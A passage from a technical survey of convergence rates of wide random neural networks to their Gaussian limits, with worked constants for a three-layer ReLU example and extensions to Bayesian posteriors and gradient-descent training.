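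The bound applies to the root mean square gap at any depth. For smooth activations, it also applies to the largest gap over the ball and the gaps between derivatives of any order. Favaro and colleagues see this as a first step towards limit theorems for geometric features of random networks, such as the number and position of their critical points.

An exponent of $1/8$ is small, since halving the bound takes 256 times the width. It is still a large improvement for the ReLU on the sphere when the input has many coordinates. Klukowski improved the logarithmic bound for one hidden layer to $7n^{-3/(4n_0-2)}$ in 2022. This exponent exceeds $1/8$ when there are at most six input coordinates, but it is about 0.001 for an image of 784 pixels. Nobody has shown that $1/8$ is the right exponent. The paper with the $1/8$ bound also proves a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ in a weaker distance, which uses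 only test functions with a bounded second derivative.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

In practice, many networks start from uniformly distributed weights, and low-precision networks may use weights with only two values. With such weights, each layer adds an ordinary central limit error to the fluctuation of the conditional covariance. Balasubramanian, Goldstein, Ross and Salim bounded the distance for whole functions in 2023, but Favaro and colleagues point out that these bounds do not apply when the hidden widths are proportional to one another.

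Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, closed this gap for finite sets of inputs. They assume a Lipschitz activation and slightly more than four finite moments for the weights, with three enough in the last layer. Their bound on the Wasserstein distance tends to zero however the widths grow relative to one another, and it does not involve the eigenvalues of the limiting covariance. If all moments of the weights are finite, the bound is a constant times

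$$\sum_{m=1}^{L} n_m^{-(1/6)^{L+1-m}+\varepsilon}$$

for any $\varepsilon>0$, where $n_m$ is the width of hidden layer $m$. At equal widths the first hidden layer dominates, and the order is $n^{-(1/6)^L+\varepsilon}$. The exponent is $1/6$ with one hidden layer, $1/36$ with two and $1/216$ with three. Halving the bound with two hidden layers takes about 70 billion times the width.

The small exponent comes from the proof. Stein's method gives a good bound, without any condition on the covariance, for test functions with three bounded derivatives, but the Wasserstein distance uses test functions that need only have bounded slope. Smoothing such a function over a scale $s$ changes it by about $s$ and makes its third derivative about $1/s^2$. If the error for smooth functions is $\delta$, the total error is about $s+\delta/s^2$, and the best choice of $s$ gives $\delta^{1/3}$. Another technical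 step introduces a square root, so together the two steps divide the exponent by 6, and the induction repeats this at every layer. With an activation that has three bounded derivatives, the factor is 2 per layer. Balasubramanian and Ross suggest that the best order is presumably $n^{-1/2}$ but that it may not hold without further assumptions.

Celli proved a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances for the output at a single input. The result assumes that the biases are Gaussian with positive variance and that the weights have finite moments up to order $5\cdot2^{L+1}$, which is 80 for three hidden layers. The proof uses Chatterjee's version of Stein's method, which measures how much the output changes when an independent copy replaces one of the network's random quantities.

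For several inputs, Celli proves a bound of the same order in the convex distance. The proof assumes twice as many moments and a covariance condition on the first hidden layer. It also assumes that the activation's average slope under the limiting Gaussian is nonzero in the later layers. The ReLU satisfies the slope condition, but the absolute value function does not, because its slopes of $+1$ and $-1$ cancel.

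Giovagnini and colleagues use Lindeberg's exchange argument from the 1920s. They replace the weights one at a time with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance, and add up the changes in the average of a smooth test function. Because the first two moments match, each replacement changes this average only through third moments, which are of order $n^{-3/2}$. The last layer has $n$ weights per output, so the total change is of order $n^{-1/2}$.

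An earlier layer has about $n^2$ weights, and the classical form of the argument gives a useful bound only if each layer is much wider than the next. Giovagnini and colleagues therefore replace the weights from the output backwards. When they reach a given layer, all later layers already have Gaussian weights, and averaging over these leaves a function on which any single unit has an effect of only order $1/n$. The $n^2$ replacements, each of size $n^{-3/2}\cdot n^{-1}$, then again add up to $n^{-1/2}$.

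These theorems require only finite third moments, but the first-layer weights must be Gaussian and the activation must be bounded and smooth, which excludes the ReLU. The activation needs three bounded derivatives if the biases are Gaussian, because the biases provide some of the smoothing, and $3\cdot2^{L-1}$ bounded derivatives if there are no biases.

At one input, and with Gaussian biases, they obtain order $n^{-1/2}$ in the total variation and Wasserstein distances. The ReLU layer with exponential weights has an error of this order, which suggests that $n^{-1/2}$ is the best possible order for general weights. In the 2-Wasserstein distance their bound is

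$$C\bigg(\frac1{\sqrt{n_L}}+\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\frac1{\sqrt{n_k}}\Big)^{1/4}\bigg).$$

The paper's introduction gives this rate as about $n^{-1/4}$, but the formula gives $n^{-1/8}$ for networks with two or more hidden layers of equal width.

The table lists the rates for $L$ hidden layers of equal width. "Full rank" means the limiting covariance of the chosen inputs must be invertible.

| Theorem | Weights | Activation | Outputs compared | Distance | Rate |
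|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and colleagues, $L=1$ | Gaussian, then random signs | Polynomial | Whole function on the sphere | Wasserstein, largest gap | $n^{-1/6}$ |
| Eldan and colleagues, $L=1$ | Gaussian, then random signs | ReLU | Whole function on the sphere | Wasserstein, mean square gap | $\log\log n/\log n$ |
| Basteri and Trevisan | Gaussian | Lipschitz | Several inputs | 2-Wasserstein | $n^{-1/2}$ |
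| Apollonio and colleagues | Gaussian | Lipschitz and some others, such as steps | One input, several outputs | Convex, Wasserstein | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | Derivative of polynomial growth | One input | Total variation, Wasserstein | $n^{-1}$, optimal |
| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | Derivative of polynomial growth | Several inputs, full rank | Convex | $n^{-1/2}$ |
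| Favaro and colleagues | Gaussian | ReLU or smooth | Whole function | 2-Wasserstein, mean square gap | $n^{-1/8}$ |
| Trevisan | Gaussian | Lipschitz | Several inputs, full rank | 2-Wasserstein | $n^{-1}$, optimal |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian | Polynomial growth | Several inputs, full rank | Total variation, 2-Wasserstein | $n^{-1}$ |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | All moments finite | Lipschitz | Several inputs | Wasserstein | $n^{-(1/6)^L+\varepsilon}$ |
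| Celli | Many finite moments, Gaussian biases | Lipschitz | One input | Kolmogorov, Wasserstein | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Celli | Many finite moments, Gaussian biases | Lipschitz, average slope not zero | Several inputs | Convex | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Giovagnini and colleagues | Third moment finite, Gaussian first layer and biases | Bounded, three bounded derivatives | One input | Total variation, Wasserstein | $n^{-1/2}$ |
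| Giovagnini and colleagues, $L\ge2$ | Third moment finite, Gaussian first layer | Bounded and smooth | One input | 2-Wasserstein | $n^{-1/8}$ |

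## What the proved bounds say about one particular network

Suppose we need a guaranteed bound on the error from replacing a network with its Gaussian limit. Our example network has three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, with $\sigma(t)=\sqrt2\max(0,t)$, Gaussian weights, $C_W=1$, no biases and a unit input, so its output has variance exactly 1. It is a convenient test case because we can calculate its distance from the limit at one input and compare each proved bound with that distance.

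### The actual distance at one input

The conditional variance $V_3$ of the output has variance $1.005^3-1=0.0151$, so the excess kurtosis is $\kappa=0.0452$. To leading order, the total variation distance is $0.0583\,\kappa=0.0026$. The next two terms of the expansion, which involve the sixth and eighth Hermite polynomials, change this by about 1%.

The same correction gives a Kolmogorov distance of 0.0010, a Wasserstein distance of 0.0028 and a 2-Wasserstein distance of 0.0046. These effects are so small that it would take about 47,000 random networks to put $\kappa$ two standard errors above zero, since the kurtosis of $N$ Gaussian draws has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/N}$.

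### Rates with every constant set to 1

Most of the theorems give a rate with an unspecified constant. Setting that constant to 1 is arbitrary, but it shows how small the exponent alone makes the bound.

| Outputs compared | Weights | Rate | Width 1,000 | Width 1,000,000 | Width needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Gaussian | $n^{-1}$ | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| Several inputs, convex distance | Gaussian | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.03 | 0.001 | 100 |
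| Whole function | Gaussian | $n^{-1/8}$ | 0.42 | 0.18 | $10^8$ |
| Several inputs | All moments finite | $n^{-1/216}$ | 0.97 | 0.94 | $10^{216}$ |

None of these numbers is a bound. The 0.001 in the first row is smaller than the actual total variation distance, so the constant in that row's bound must be at least 2.6.

The last row comes from the theorem of Balasubramanian and Ross. The table leaves out their bound's smaller terms for the later layers. A bound of 0.94 is useless, because even a network that always outputs 0 has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.80 from the standard Gaussian.

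These numbers reflect the proof methods, not the true error. With uniformly distributed weights and an input with many coordinates, the excess kurtosis of our network is about 0.038 instead of 0.045. So at a single input, the network with the worst guarantee in the table is slightly closer to its limit than the network with the best guarantee.

Less is known about whole functions, because nobody has computed the true distance for a deep ReLU network. The earlier example with the activation $t^2$ shows that some of the difficulty is inherent.

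### Bounds with computed constants

For our network we can turn two of the earlier arguments into explicit bounds. The inequality that Favaro and colleagues obtain by applying Stein's equation twice puts the total variation distance below $8\operatorname{Var}(V_3)=0.12$ and the Wasserstein distance below $4\operatorname{Var}(V_3)=0.06$. Basteri and Trevisan's recursion becomes

$$D_{\ell+1}\le\sqrt2\,D_\ell+\sqrt{\tfrac{5}{1000}},\qquad D_1=0,$$

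which gives 0.07, 0.17 and finally 0.31 for the output, in 2-Wasserstein distance.

Both calculations rely on the fact that, for the ReLU at one input, the mean of $V_L$ equals the limit and its variance has a closed formula. For tanh, the inequality with the factor 8 still holds, but to use it we would need a proved numerical upper bound on $\operatorname{Var}(V_L)$. The estimates that Favaro and colleagues use bound this variance by $C/n$ with an unspecified $C$.

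Celli set out in January 2026 to make every constant explicit, including the dependence on depth, weight moments and activation. For Gaussian weights and a critical ReLU network without biases, Celli's bound on the Kolmogorov distance is

$$3\sqrt5\,\Big(9+\sqrt{5\pi}\,\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{n_0}}\Big)\sqrt{\sum_\ell\frac1{n_\ell}},$$

and the bound on the Wasserstein distance of the output, rescaled to variance 1, is $16\sqrt{\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell}$. For our network these are 4.8 and 0.88. The true distances are 0.0010 and 0.0028.

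| Bound | Distance | Value | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Total variation | 0.12 | 0.0026 |
| Favaro and colleagues | Wasserstein | 0.06 | 0.0028 |
| Basteri and Trevisan | 2-Wasserstein | 0.31 | 0.0046 |
| Celli | Kolmogorov | 4.8 | 0.0010 |
| Celli | Wasserstein | 0.88 | 0.0028 |

Both of Celli's values are larger than the trivial bounds, which are 1/2 for the Kolmogorov distance and 0.80 for the Wasserstein distance. Changing the length of the input to a ReLU network without biases only rescales the output, which doesn't change the Kolmogorov distance. We can therefore let $|x|$ shrink to 0, which lowers the Kolmogorov bound slightly, to 3.3. Even then, that bound falls below 1/2 only at about 44,000 units per layer. The Wasserstein bound falls below 0.80 at about 1,200 units per layer.

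The excess has three sources. First, Celli's estimate of the variance of the conditional variance is about 19 times too large. Putting the exact moments into Celli's inequality lowers the bound from 4.8 to about 1.07. Second, 0.94 of this comes from terms for the central limit error of the last layer, which are needed for general weights but are zero for Gaussian weights. Third, the remaining term, $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(V_3)}=0.12$, is the square root of the variance, while the true distance is proportional to the variance itself.

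That last 0.12 matches the number in the first row of the table, although one bound is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the other of order $n^{-1}$. They agree because $\sqrt v$ and $8v$ are equal at $v=1/64$, or 0.0156, and our network's $v$ is almost exactly that. The bound with the optimal rate is smaller only for networks closer to Gaussian than this one.

Celli's main theorem for general weights requires biases with positive variance, so it does not cover our network as it stands. If we add biases of variance 1 and draw the weights from a uniform distribution, the bound exceeds $10^{150}$, whatever the value of a numerical constant that Celli leaves unevaluated. Getting the bound below 1 would take layers of more than $10^{300}$ units. Celli writes that longer calculations would give much sharper constants, and that these estimates are meant to show how the parameters affect convergence.

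Bounded activations avoid most of this growth. For tanh with Gaussian weights, $C_W=1$, and $C_b=2$, the first term of Celli's bound at width 1,000 is 33. That is still too large to be useful, but the term would be below 1/2 at a width of a few million.

### More than one output or input

The constants also depend on how many outputs we compare, counting each output unit at each input separately. The convex distance bound of Favaro and colleagues has exponent 65/24, so going from one output to ten multiplies the constant by 511, and going from one to a hundred multiplies it by about 260,000. Since the bound falls like $n^{-1/2}$, keeping it fixed while doubling the number of outputs requires 43 times the width. They report that the exponent falls to 53/24 for several output units at a single input. With one hidden layer and a bounded activation, classical theorems for sums of vectors lower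 it to 7/4. In Celli's theorem for $d$ inputs, one of the factors is $d^{\,d+6}$, which is $10^{16}$ for ten inputs.

Part of this growth is real. If our network has 1,000 output units and a single input, all the outputs share $V_3$, so the average of their squares is close to $V_3$ and varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.13. For 1,000 independent Gaussians, the standard deviation would be only 0.045. The total variation distance from the Gaussian limit is therefore at least about 0.47 for all the outputs together, although it is 0.0026 for each output separately.

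The similarity of the inputs matters as well, through the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting covariance. This is what Basteri and Trevisan's bound gives for two unit inputs to a single ReLU layer of 1,000 units:

| Angle between inputs | Smallest eigenvalue | Bound on 2-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 1.2 |
| 1° | 0.00015 | 11.5 |

The growth in the last column is an artefact. Two inputs one degree apart have outputs with a root mean square difference of only 0.017, so we can treat them as the same input. Applying the single-input bound to both coordinates then gives 0.10, and adding 0.017 twice, once for the network and once for the limit, gives 0.13 instead of 11.5.

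With three hidden layers, the eigenvalue factor in the convex distance bound is about 160 times larger at 10° than at 90°. But as Favaro and colleagues point out, the convex distance does not change under an invertible linear map, so we can replace the two outputs with the first output and the rescaled difference between them. For nearly equal inputs to our network, that difference has an excess kurtosis of about 0.045, the same as that of a single output. So the two outputs are probably about as close to jointly Gaussian at 1° as at 90°.

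### From chosen inputs to the whole function

A second weakness of a bound for a finite set of inputs is that its constant changes with the set. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (October 2026), Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar track how Basteri and Trevisan's constant changes as inputs are added. If the smallest positive eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of inputs $m$, the 2-Wasserstein distance for one hidden layer of width $n$ is at most $D\sqrt{m/n}$, where $D$ does not depend on the inputs chosen. For 60,000 training examples and a width of 1,000, the bound is $7.7\,D$.

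The factor $\sqrt m$ disappears if we measure the error as a root mean square over the inputs. We can then place the inputs on a grid and refine it without making the bound worse, which in the limit bounds the mean square gap over the whole region. For polynomial activations this also bounds the largest gap, because a polynomial of fixed degree cannot have an arbitrarily narrow spike. This gives a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$, with a computable constant, on the largest gap between the network and the Gaussian process over any closed and bounded set of inputs.

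For the activation $\sigma(t)=t$, a single input coordinate between $-1$ and 1, biases in the hidden layer, and all variances equal to 1, the formula of Wiederhold and colleagues gives a bound of $34/\sqrt n$, or 1.07 at width 1,000. The maximum of the limit function on this interval has a root mean square of about 1.8, so the bound is barely informative. The constant, which is 34 here, contains the factor $(r+1)^{n_0}$ for a polynomial activation of degree $r$ and $n_0$ input coordinates. This factor is about $5\times10^{47}$ for a quadratic activation and 100 coordinates.

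The theorem does not apply to our network, because its eigenvalue condition fails for the ReLU. The condition requires the rank of the covariance matrix to stay bounded as inputs are added, which happens only for activations like polynomials. Wiederhold and colleagues sketch how a weaker condition could replace it, though the rate would be slower and would get worse with the number of coordinates. The theorem also covers only one hidden layer. Basteri and Trevisan's method for going from one layer to the next does not work for polynomials of degree two or more, because it needs an activation of bounded slope. For a deep ReLU network, the bound of order $n^{-1/8}$ remains the one to use, but nobody has computed its constant. Favaro and colleagues explain that the constant depends on traces of integral operators, which cannot be expressed directly in terms of the network's parameters.

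### Rare events

A small total variation distance gives little information about an event whose probability is much smaller than that distance. The next table gives the probability that our network's output is more than $t$ standard deviations from 0. We get this probability by averaging the Gaussian probability over the distribution of $V_3$.

| $t$ | Gaussian limit | Network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
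| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 1.1 |
| 4 | $6.3\times10^{-5}$ | $9.1\times10^{-5}$ | 1.4 |
| 5 | $5.7\times10^{-7}$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 |
| 6 | $2.0\times10^{-9}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | 6 |

At six standard deviations the Gaussian limit is wrong by a factor of 6, but the absolute error is about $10^{-8}$, a negligible part of the total variation distance of 0.0026. If we knew only that the distance is 0.0026, the probability of exceeding five standard deviations could be about 4,500 times the Gaussian value.

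The error is large because a Gaussian tail is very sensitive to the variance. When $V_3$ is one standard deviation above its mean, at 1.12, the probability of exceeding six standard deviations rises almost eightfold. The probability falls nearly to zero when $V_3$ is one standard deviation below its mean, but this decrease can't exceed the original probability, so the average over networks goes up. The leading correction gives a ratio of 3.3 at six standard deviations, which captures only part of this effect. The three layers would need about 11,000 units each for the limit to be accurate to 10% at five standard deviations.

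Direct simulation is impractical here because it would take billions of networks to see a hundred outputs beyond six standard deviations. It takes far less computation to draw only the hidden layers, compute $V_3$, and evaluate the Gaussian tail with that variance exactly. Averaging over ten thousand draws gives the probability to within about 4%. The method works for any activation, as long as the last layer has Gaussian weights.

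### A checklist for certifying an architecture

1. Check every hypothesis against the actual network. Our network has no biases, which excludes Celli's general theorem, and its activation is not a polynomial, which excludes the bound on the largest gap by Wiederhold and colleagues. With several inputs, check that the limiting covariance is invertible.

2. Compute the constants and compare the result with the trivial bound, which is 1 for total variation, 1/2 for the Kolmogorov distance of a symmetric output, and 0.80 standard deviations for the Wasserstein distance (the value for a network that always outputs 0). If a constant is unspecified, estimate $\operatorname{Var}(V_L)$ and the mean of $V_L$ by simulation instead, and treat the result as a measurement with a sampling error.

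3. Choose the distance that fits the question. Total variation suits the probability of an event that is not too rare, and Wasserstein distance suits the average of a function with bounded slope. Neither helps with tail probabilities, which need the distribution of $V_L$. A bound for one output does not cover many outputs jointly. Read the distance off the theorem itself, since Celli's abstract, for example, announces a rate in total variation, while the theorem bounds the Kolmogorov distance.

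4. Check that the depth is within range. At width 1,000, the bound $8\operatorname{Var}(V_L)$ for the ReLU exceeds 1 from 24 hidden layers on, when the actual distance is still about 0.02. Basteri and Trevisan's recursion passes 1 at six layers. Celli's condition for depth and width growing together already asks for more than $2^{54}$ units per layer, or about $1.8\times10^{16}$, at three hidden layers.

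## Bayesian posteriors and trained networks

The bounds so far compare a random network with its Gaussian limit before either is fitted to data, but most users care about the fitted network. Bayesian inference updates the whole prior over weights, whereas gradient descent starts from one random draw of the weights and adjusts it to reduce the training error. Repeating gradient descent from fresh random weights also gives a distribution over functions, but it usually differs from the Bayesian posterior. Extending the bounds to posteriors requires knowing how much the data can amplify the difference between the network's prior and its Gaussian limit, and extending them to gradient descent requires knowing how the weights move during training.

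### From the prior to the posterior

Let $Z$ be the network's outputs at the training and test inputs under the prior, and let $G$ be the same outputs in the Gaussian limit. The likelihood $\mathcal L(Z)$ measures how well the outputs at the training inputs match the observed values $y_i$. With Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ it is $\exp(-\sum_i(Z_i-y_i)^2/2s^2)$, up to a constant factor. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an event $B$ is

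$$p=\frac{\mathbb E[1_B(Z)\,\mathcal L(Z)]}{\mathbb E[\mathcal L(Z)]}.$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data were under the prior. For the limit, replace $Z$ by $G$. Setting $h=(1_B-p)\,\mathcal L$ makes $\mathbb E[h(Z)]=0$, so

$$p-\frac{\mathbb E[1_B(G)\,\mathcal L(G)]}{\mathbb E[\mathcal L(G)]}=\frac{\mathbb E[h(Z)]-\mathbb E[h(G)]}{\mathbb E[\mathcal L(G)]}.$$

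The values of $h$ lie in an interval whose length is the largest value $M$ of the likelihood. If $\delta$ is the total variation distance between $Z$ and $G$, the numerator is at most $M\delta$, and the total variation distance between the two posteriors is at most

$$\frac{M}{\mathbb E[\mathcal L(G)]}\;\delta .$$

A rate for random networks gives the same rate for posteriors, as long as the data stay fixed while the width grows. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) proved the limit without a rate. Trevisan (2023) proved the first rate, $1/n$ in Wasserstein distance, for Gaussian weights, a Lipschitz activation, and a bounded likelihood with bounded slope. This rate requires the limiting covariance on the combined training and test inputs to be invertible at every layer. Without this condition, the rate is $1/\sqrt n$. Celli and Peccati obtained $1/n$ in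 total variation under a similar condition, for any bounded and continuous likelihood, including when the data contain observations of the function's derivatives. The constants in these theorems are unspecified.

The factor $M/\mathbb E[\mathcal L(G)]$ can grow exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose the outputs at the training inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the observations have a mean square of 1.1, as the model predicts. Each example then multiplies the factor by $\sqrt{11}\,e^{1/2}\approx5.5$. In the last section, the network with three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units had $\delta=0.0026$ for one output. Even if $\delta$ were no larger for several outputs together, the bound on the posterior would be 0.014 after one example, 0.43 after three, and a useless 2.3 after four. The factor is this large because the inequality must hold even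 when the whole error of the prior lies where the likelihood is high.

### Learning the scale from the data

Actual errors also grow with the data, but far more slowly. Suppose we observe many output units of the same network at a single input, with negligible noise. These outputs share the conditional variance $V_3$, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.12 under the prior, so they carry information about it. In the Gaussian limit, the variance is exactly 1 whatever we observe.

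Suppose the observed outputs have a mean square of 1.25. The posterior mode of $\log V_3$ then corresponds to a variance of 1.01 after 10 observations, 1.10 after 100 and 1.22 after 1,000. The finite network predicts a variance near this value for the next output unit, while the Gaussian process still predicts 1. The data are also nearly impossible under the Gaussian process, because a mean square of 1.25 over 1,000 independent standard Gaussians is more than five standard deviations above the expected value of 1. For the finite network, a variance of 1.25 is only about two standard deviations from the mean.

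The data and the prior have equal weight when the number of observations is about $2/\operatorname{Var}(\log V_L)$. For the ReLU network this is $0.4\,n/L$, or 133 observations here. So in this example the Gaussian process describes the posterior well only if the number of observations is small compared with $n/L$, even if the prior is very close to Gaussian.

### Small Bayesian networks in 2018

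Matthews and colleagues made the first systematic comparison for deep networks in the same 2018 paper as their limit theorem. They used networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and sampled the posterior with long Markov chains, which give the exact posterior if run for long enough. They compared the results with exact Gaussian process inference on six small datasets.

| Dataset | Training points | Input dimension | Agreement |
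|---|---|---|---|
| Small regression | 3 | 1 | Very close |
| Small XOR | 4 | 2 | Very close |
| Random targets | 10 | 4 | Close |
| Snelson | 100 | 1 | Very close |
| Smooth XOR | 100 | 2 | Close |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 100 | 6 | Poor |

On the small XOR problem, the logarithms of the two marginal likelihoods differed by less than 1. On the random targets, the network's posterior was slightly more concentrated than the Gaussian process's. On the yacht data, where the task is to predict the drag on a hull from six measurements, the two models made different predictions for the 208 test cases, and the finite network's were significantly better. The network had this advantage even though Matthews and colleagues had chosen the noise and weight variances for the three larger datasets to suit the Gaussian process.

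The close agreement elsewhere is surprising, because a critical ReLU network of this shape has an excess kurtosis of about 1 under the prior. By the estimate $0.4\,n/L$, agreement would be close only up to about seven observations, but this assumes that each observation provides independent information. A hundred noisy observations of a smooth function of one variable are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The yacht data may have been the exception because inputs are farther apart in six dimensions, but one dataset is not enough to tell.

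Matthews and colleagues warned against extrapolating to larger problems. They could not test any, because the Bayesian network took 44 hours on ten processor cores for the Snelson data alone, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds. They recommended that researchers routinely compare Bayesian networks with the matching Gaussian process, because some published results would probably have been much the same with either model.

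### Training a very wide network

Gradient descent is easiest to analyse when the network behaves like a linear function of its weights. Write $\theta$ for all the weights, scaled to have variance 1 at the start, with the factors $1/\sqrt n$ moved into the formula for the network. The linearised network is the first-order expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

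A very wide network stays close to its linearisation during training, because the change in the output is spread over so many weights that each moves only by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which hardly affects the gradient. The neural tangent kernel $k(x,x')$, the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, then stays nearly constant. Let $X$ be the set of training inputs and $k$ the matrix of the kernel on them. With squared error and very small steps, the linearised network's output after training time $t$ (the step size times the number of steps) is

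$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-k(x,X)\,(I-e^{-kt})\,k^{-1}\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

This is a linear function of the initial outputs, which are jointly Gaussian at infinite width. The output of an infinitely wide trained network is therefore Gaussian at every time $t$.

The resulting Gaussian process generally differs from the Bayesian posterior. An example is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units with the factor $\sqrt2$, a training example with output 1 and no noise, and a test input at a right angle to the training input. The limit kernel is 1 at the training input and 0.318 between the two inputs. The infinite-width tangent kernel is also 0.318 between them, but it is 2 at the training input because training also changes the weights into the hidden layer. After long training, the prediction has mean $0.318/2=0.159$ and variance 0.92, while the Bayesian posterior has mean 0.318 and variance 0.90.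 If gradient descent trains only the last layer's weights, the tangent kernel equals the limit kernel, and the two distributions agree.

### A bound for trained networks

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bounded the distance between a trained network of finite width and this Gaussian process $G_t$. They consider one hidden layer of width $n$, train all the weights, and compare the output $f_t(x)$ at one test input with the limit at the same training time. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width tangent kernel on the training inputs. For a number $r\ge5$ that one can choose, their theorem states that

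$$W_2^2\big(f_t(x),G_t(x)\big)\le r\left(\frac{a_1\log n}{\lambda^3\,n\,n_0}+\frac{a_2\,n_0\,(1+t^8)}{\lambda^r\,n^{r/4}}\right),$$

where $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, $n_0$ is the number of input coordinates, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not depend on $n$, $n_0$ or $t$. At a fixed training time, the distance is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- The initial weights are independent Gaussians.
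- The infinite-width tangent kernel on the training inputs is positive definite. This holds for training inputs in general position if the activation is not a polynomial.
- The activation and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but the ReLU does not, although Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold for it too.
- The width is large enough compared with the size of the training data and $1/\lambda$.

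The last assumption requires very wide networks. For a tanh network without biases, with orthogonal training inputs, $|x|^2/n_0=1$, outputs of $\pm1$ and $r=5$, $\lambda$ is 0.86. The width must then be about 12,000 for one training example, 3.4 million for ten, and 2 billion for a hundred, growing roughly as the cube of the number of examples. The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ are unspecified, so the theorem gives a rate but no numerical bound for a particular network.

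The proof compares the network with its linearisation, and the linearisation with $G_t$. The network stays close to its linearisation for nearly all initial weights. The factor $t^8$ comes from rare draws of the initial weights for which the tangent kernel may be almost singular, so the proof lacks a good bound on how far the weights move. A larger $r$ reduces the effect of these draws but raises the power of $1/\lambda$ in the bound. For example, if the training time grows like $n^{1/4}$, $r$ must be 12 to bring the second term down to order $1/n$, and the factor $\lambda^{-12}$ is a trillion if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

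The paper proves a bound of order $(1+t^2)/n$ on the squared distance between the linearised network and $G_t$ at a test input. The theorem's formula omits this term. The omission makes no difference at a fixed training time, but if the training time grows with the width, the combined bound from the two steps tends to zero only when $t$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The $t^2$ is probably avoidable, because the linearised network's predictions converge during training when the tangent kernel is well away from singular.

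Mosig García and colleagues think a finer analysis could also bring the rate for trained networks closer to the rate before training, where the squared distance is of order $n^{-2}$ for an invertible limiting covariance. They trained 10,000 sigmoid networks on a single example at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the measured distance fell as a power of the width. They estimate that sampling error would obscure the distance at widths above about 650, even with 10,000 networks.

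For deep networks, no comparable bound exists for general activations. The theorem of Zhang and Hayou on residual networks during training requires linear activations.

### Is the infinite-width limit a good description of real networks?

Many researchers regard the infinite-width limit as a good first description of wide networks, with corrections added if necessary. Early experiments supported this view. Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that fully connected networks trained by gradient descent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) became more accurate as they grew wider, approaching the accuracy of the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process usually predicted better than any of the finite networks.

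Others object that the limit removes neural networks' ability to learn features, which is what makes them useful. A feature is a quantity that a hidden layer computes from the input, such as the presence of an edge in an image. Neal called the limit "disappointing" in the 1990s because its hidden units do not represent features of the data. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, traces the problem to the kernel, which at infinite width depends only on the architecture and the weight variances, so the data cannot change it. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin take a similar position in their 2022 book, where corrections of order $L/n$ allow a network to learn features.

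In the earlier example with $V_3$, the simplest case of this effect, the finite network learned the right scale only through its random conditional variance. With several inputs, the conditional covariance also determines which inputs the last layer treats as similar. Unlike a Gaussian process, a finite network can learn this from the data.

Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, tried to separate this loss from the benefits of width. A wider network can represent more functions, which may hide any harm from losing features. They therefore studied deep Gaussian processes, which also arise from networks with bottlenecks and can approximate any function even at width 1. As the width grows, these models become ordinary Gaussian processes. In one example, a deep Gaussian process of width 1 fitted a noisy step function well, while wide ones could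 not reproduce the jump. In their experiments, a width of 1 or 2 often gave the best predictions.

Ordinary networks need more units to represent the target function, but Pleiss and Cunningham also found a best width for them. The best width was at most 16 hidden units on datasets of up to 1,000 examples and about 500 on CIFAR-10, and wider networks did worse. The finding applies to Bayesian networks and to networks trained with a penalty on the squared size of the weights (L2 regularisation or weight decay). It does not necessarily hold for networks trained without the penalty. This restriction is important because a network's accuracy often keeps improving with width.

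The largest direct comparison from this period, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), found that neither finite nor infinite networks were clearly better. They trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with small steps and no weight decay, the conditions under which the linearised description should hold, and then changed one part of the setup at a time. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels.

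The infinite fully connected network was more accurate than the finite one, even when the finite one used large steps, weight decay or early stopping. Averaging the predictions of several finite networks with different initial weights removed this difference. The finite networks were therefore worse mainly because their predictions depended on the random starting point, not because they had learned worse features. The infinite convolutional network without pooling was also more accurate than the finite one when the finite one was trained without weight decay and early stopping. Adding both raised the finite network's accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, above that of the infinite one. With pooling, which averages over positions in the image, the finite convolutional network was more accurate even without them.

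With improved preprocessing and data augmentation, the best accuracies of the infinite networks were 62% for the fully connected architecture, 73% for the convolutional one without pooling and 85% for the one with pooling. The Gaussian process with the limit kernel usually predicted better than the one with the tangent kernel, although the limit kernel corresponds to training only the last layer. Computing the kernel for the whole dataset took about 1,200 GPU hours for the pooled architecture.

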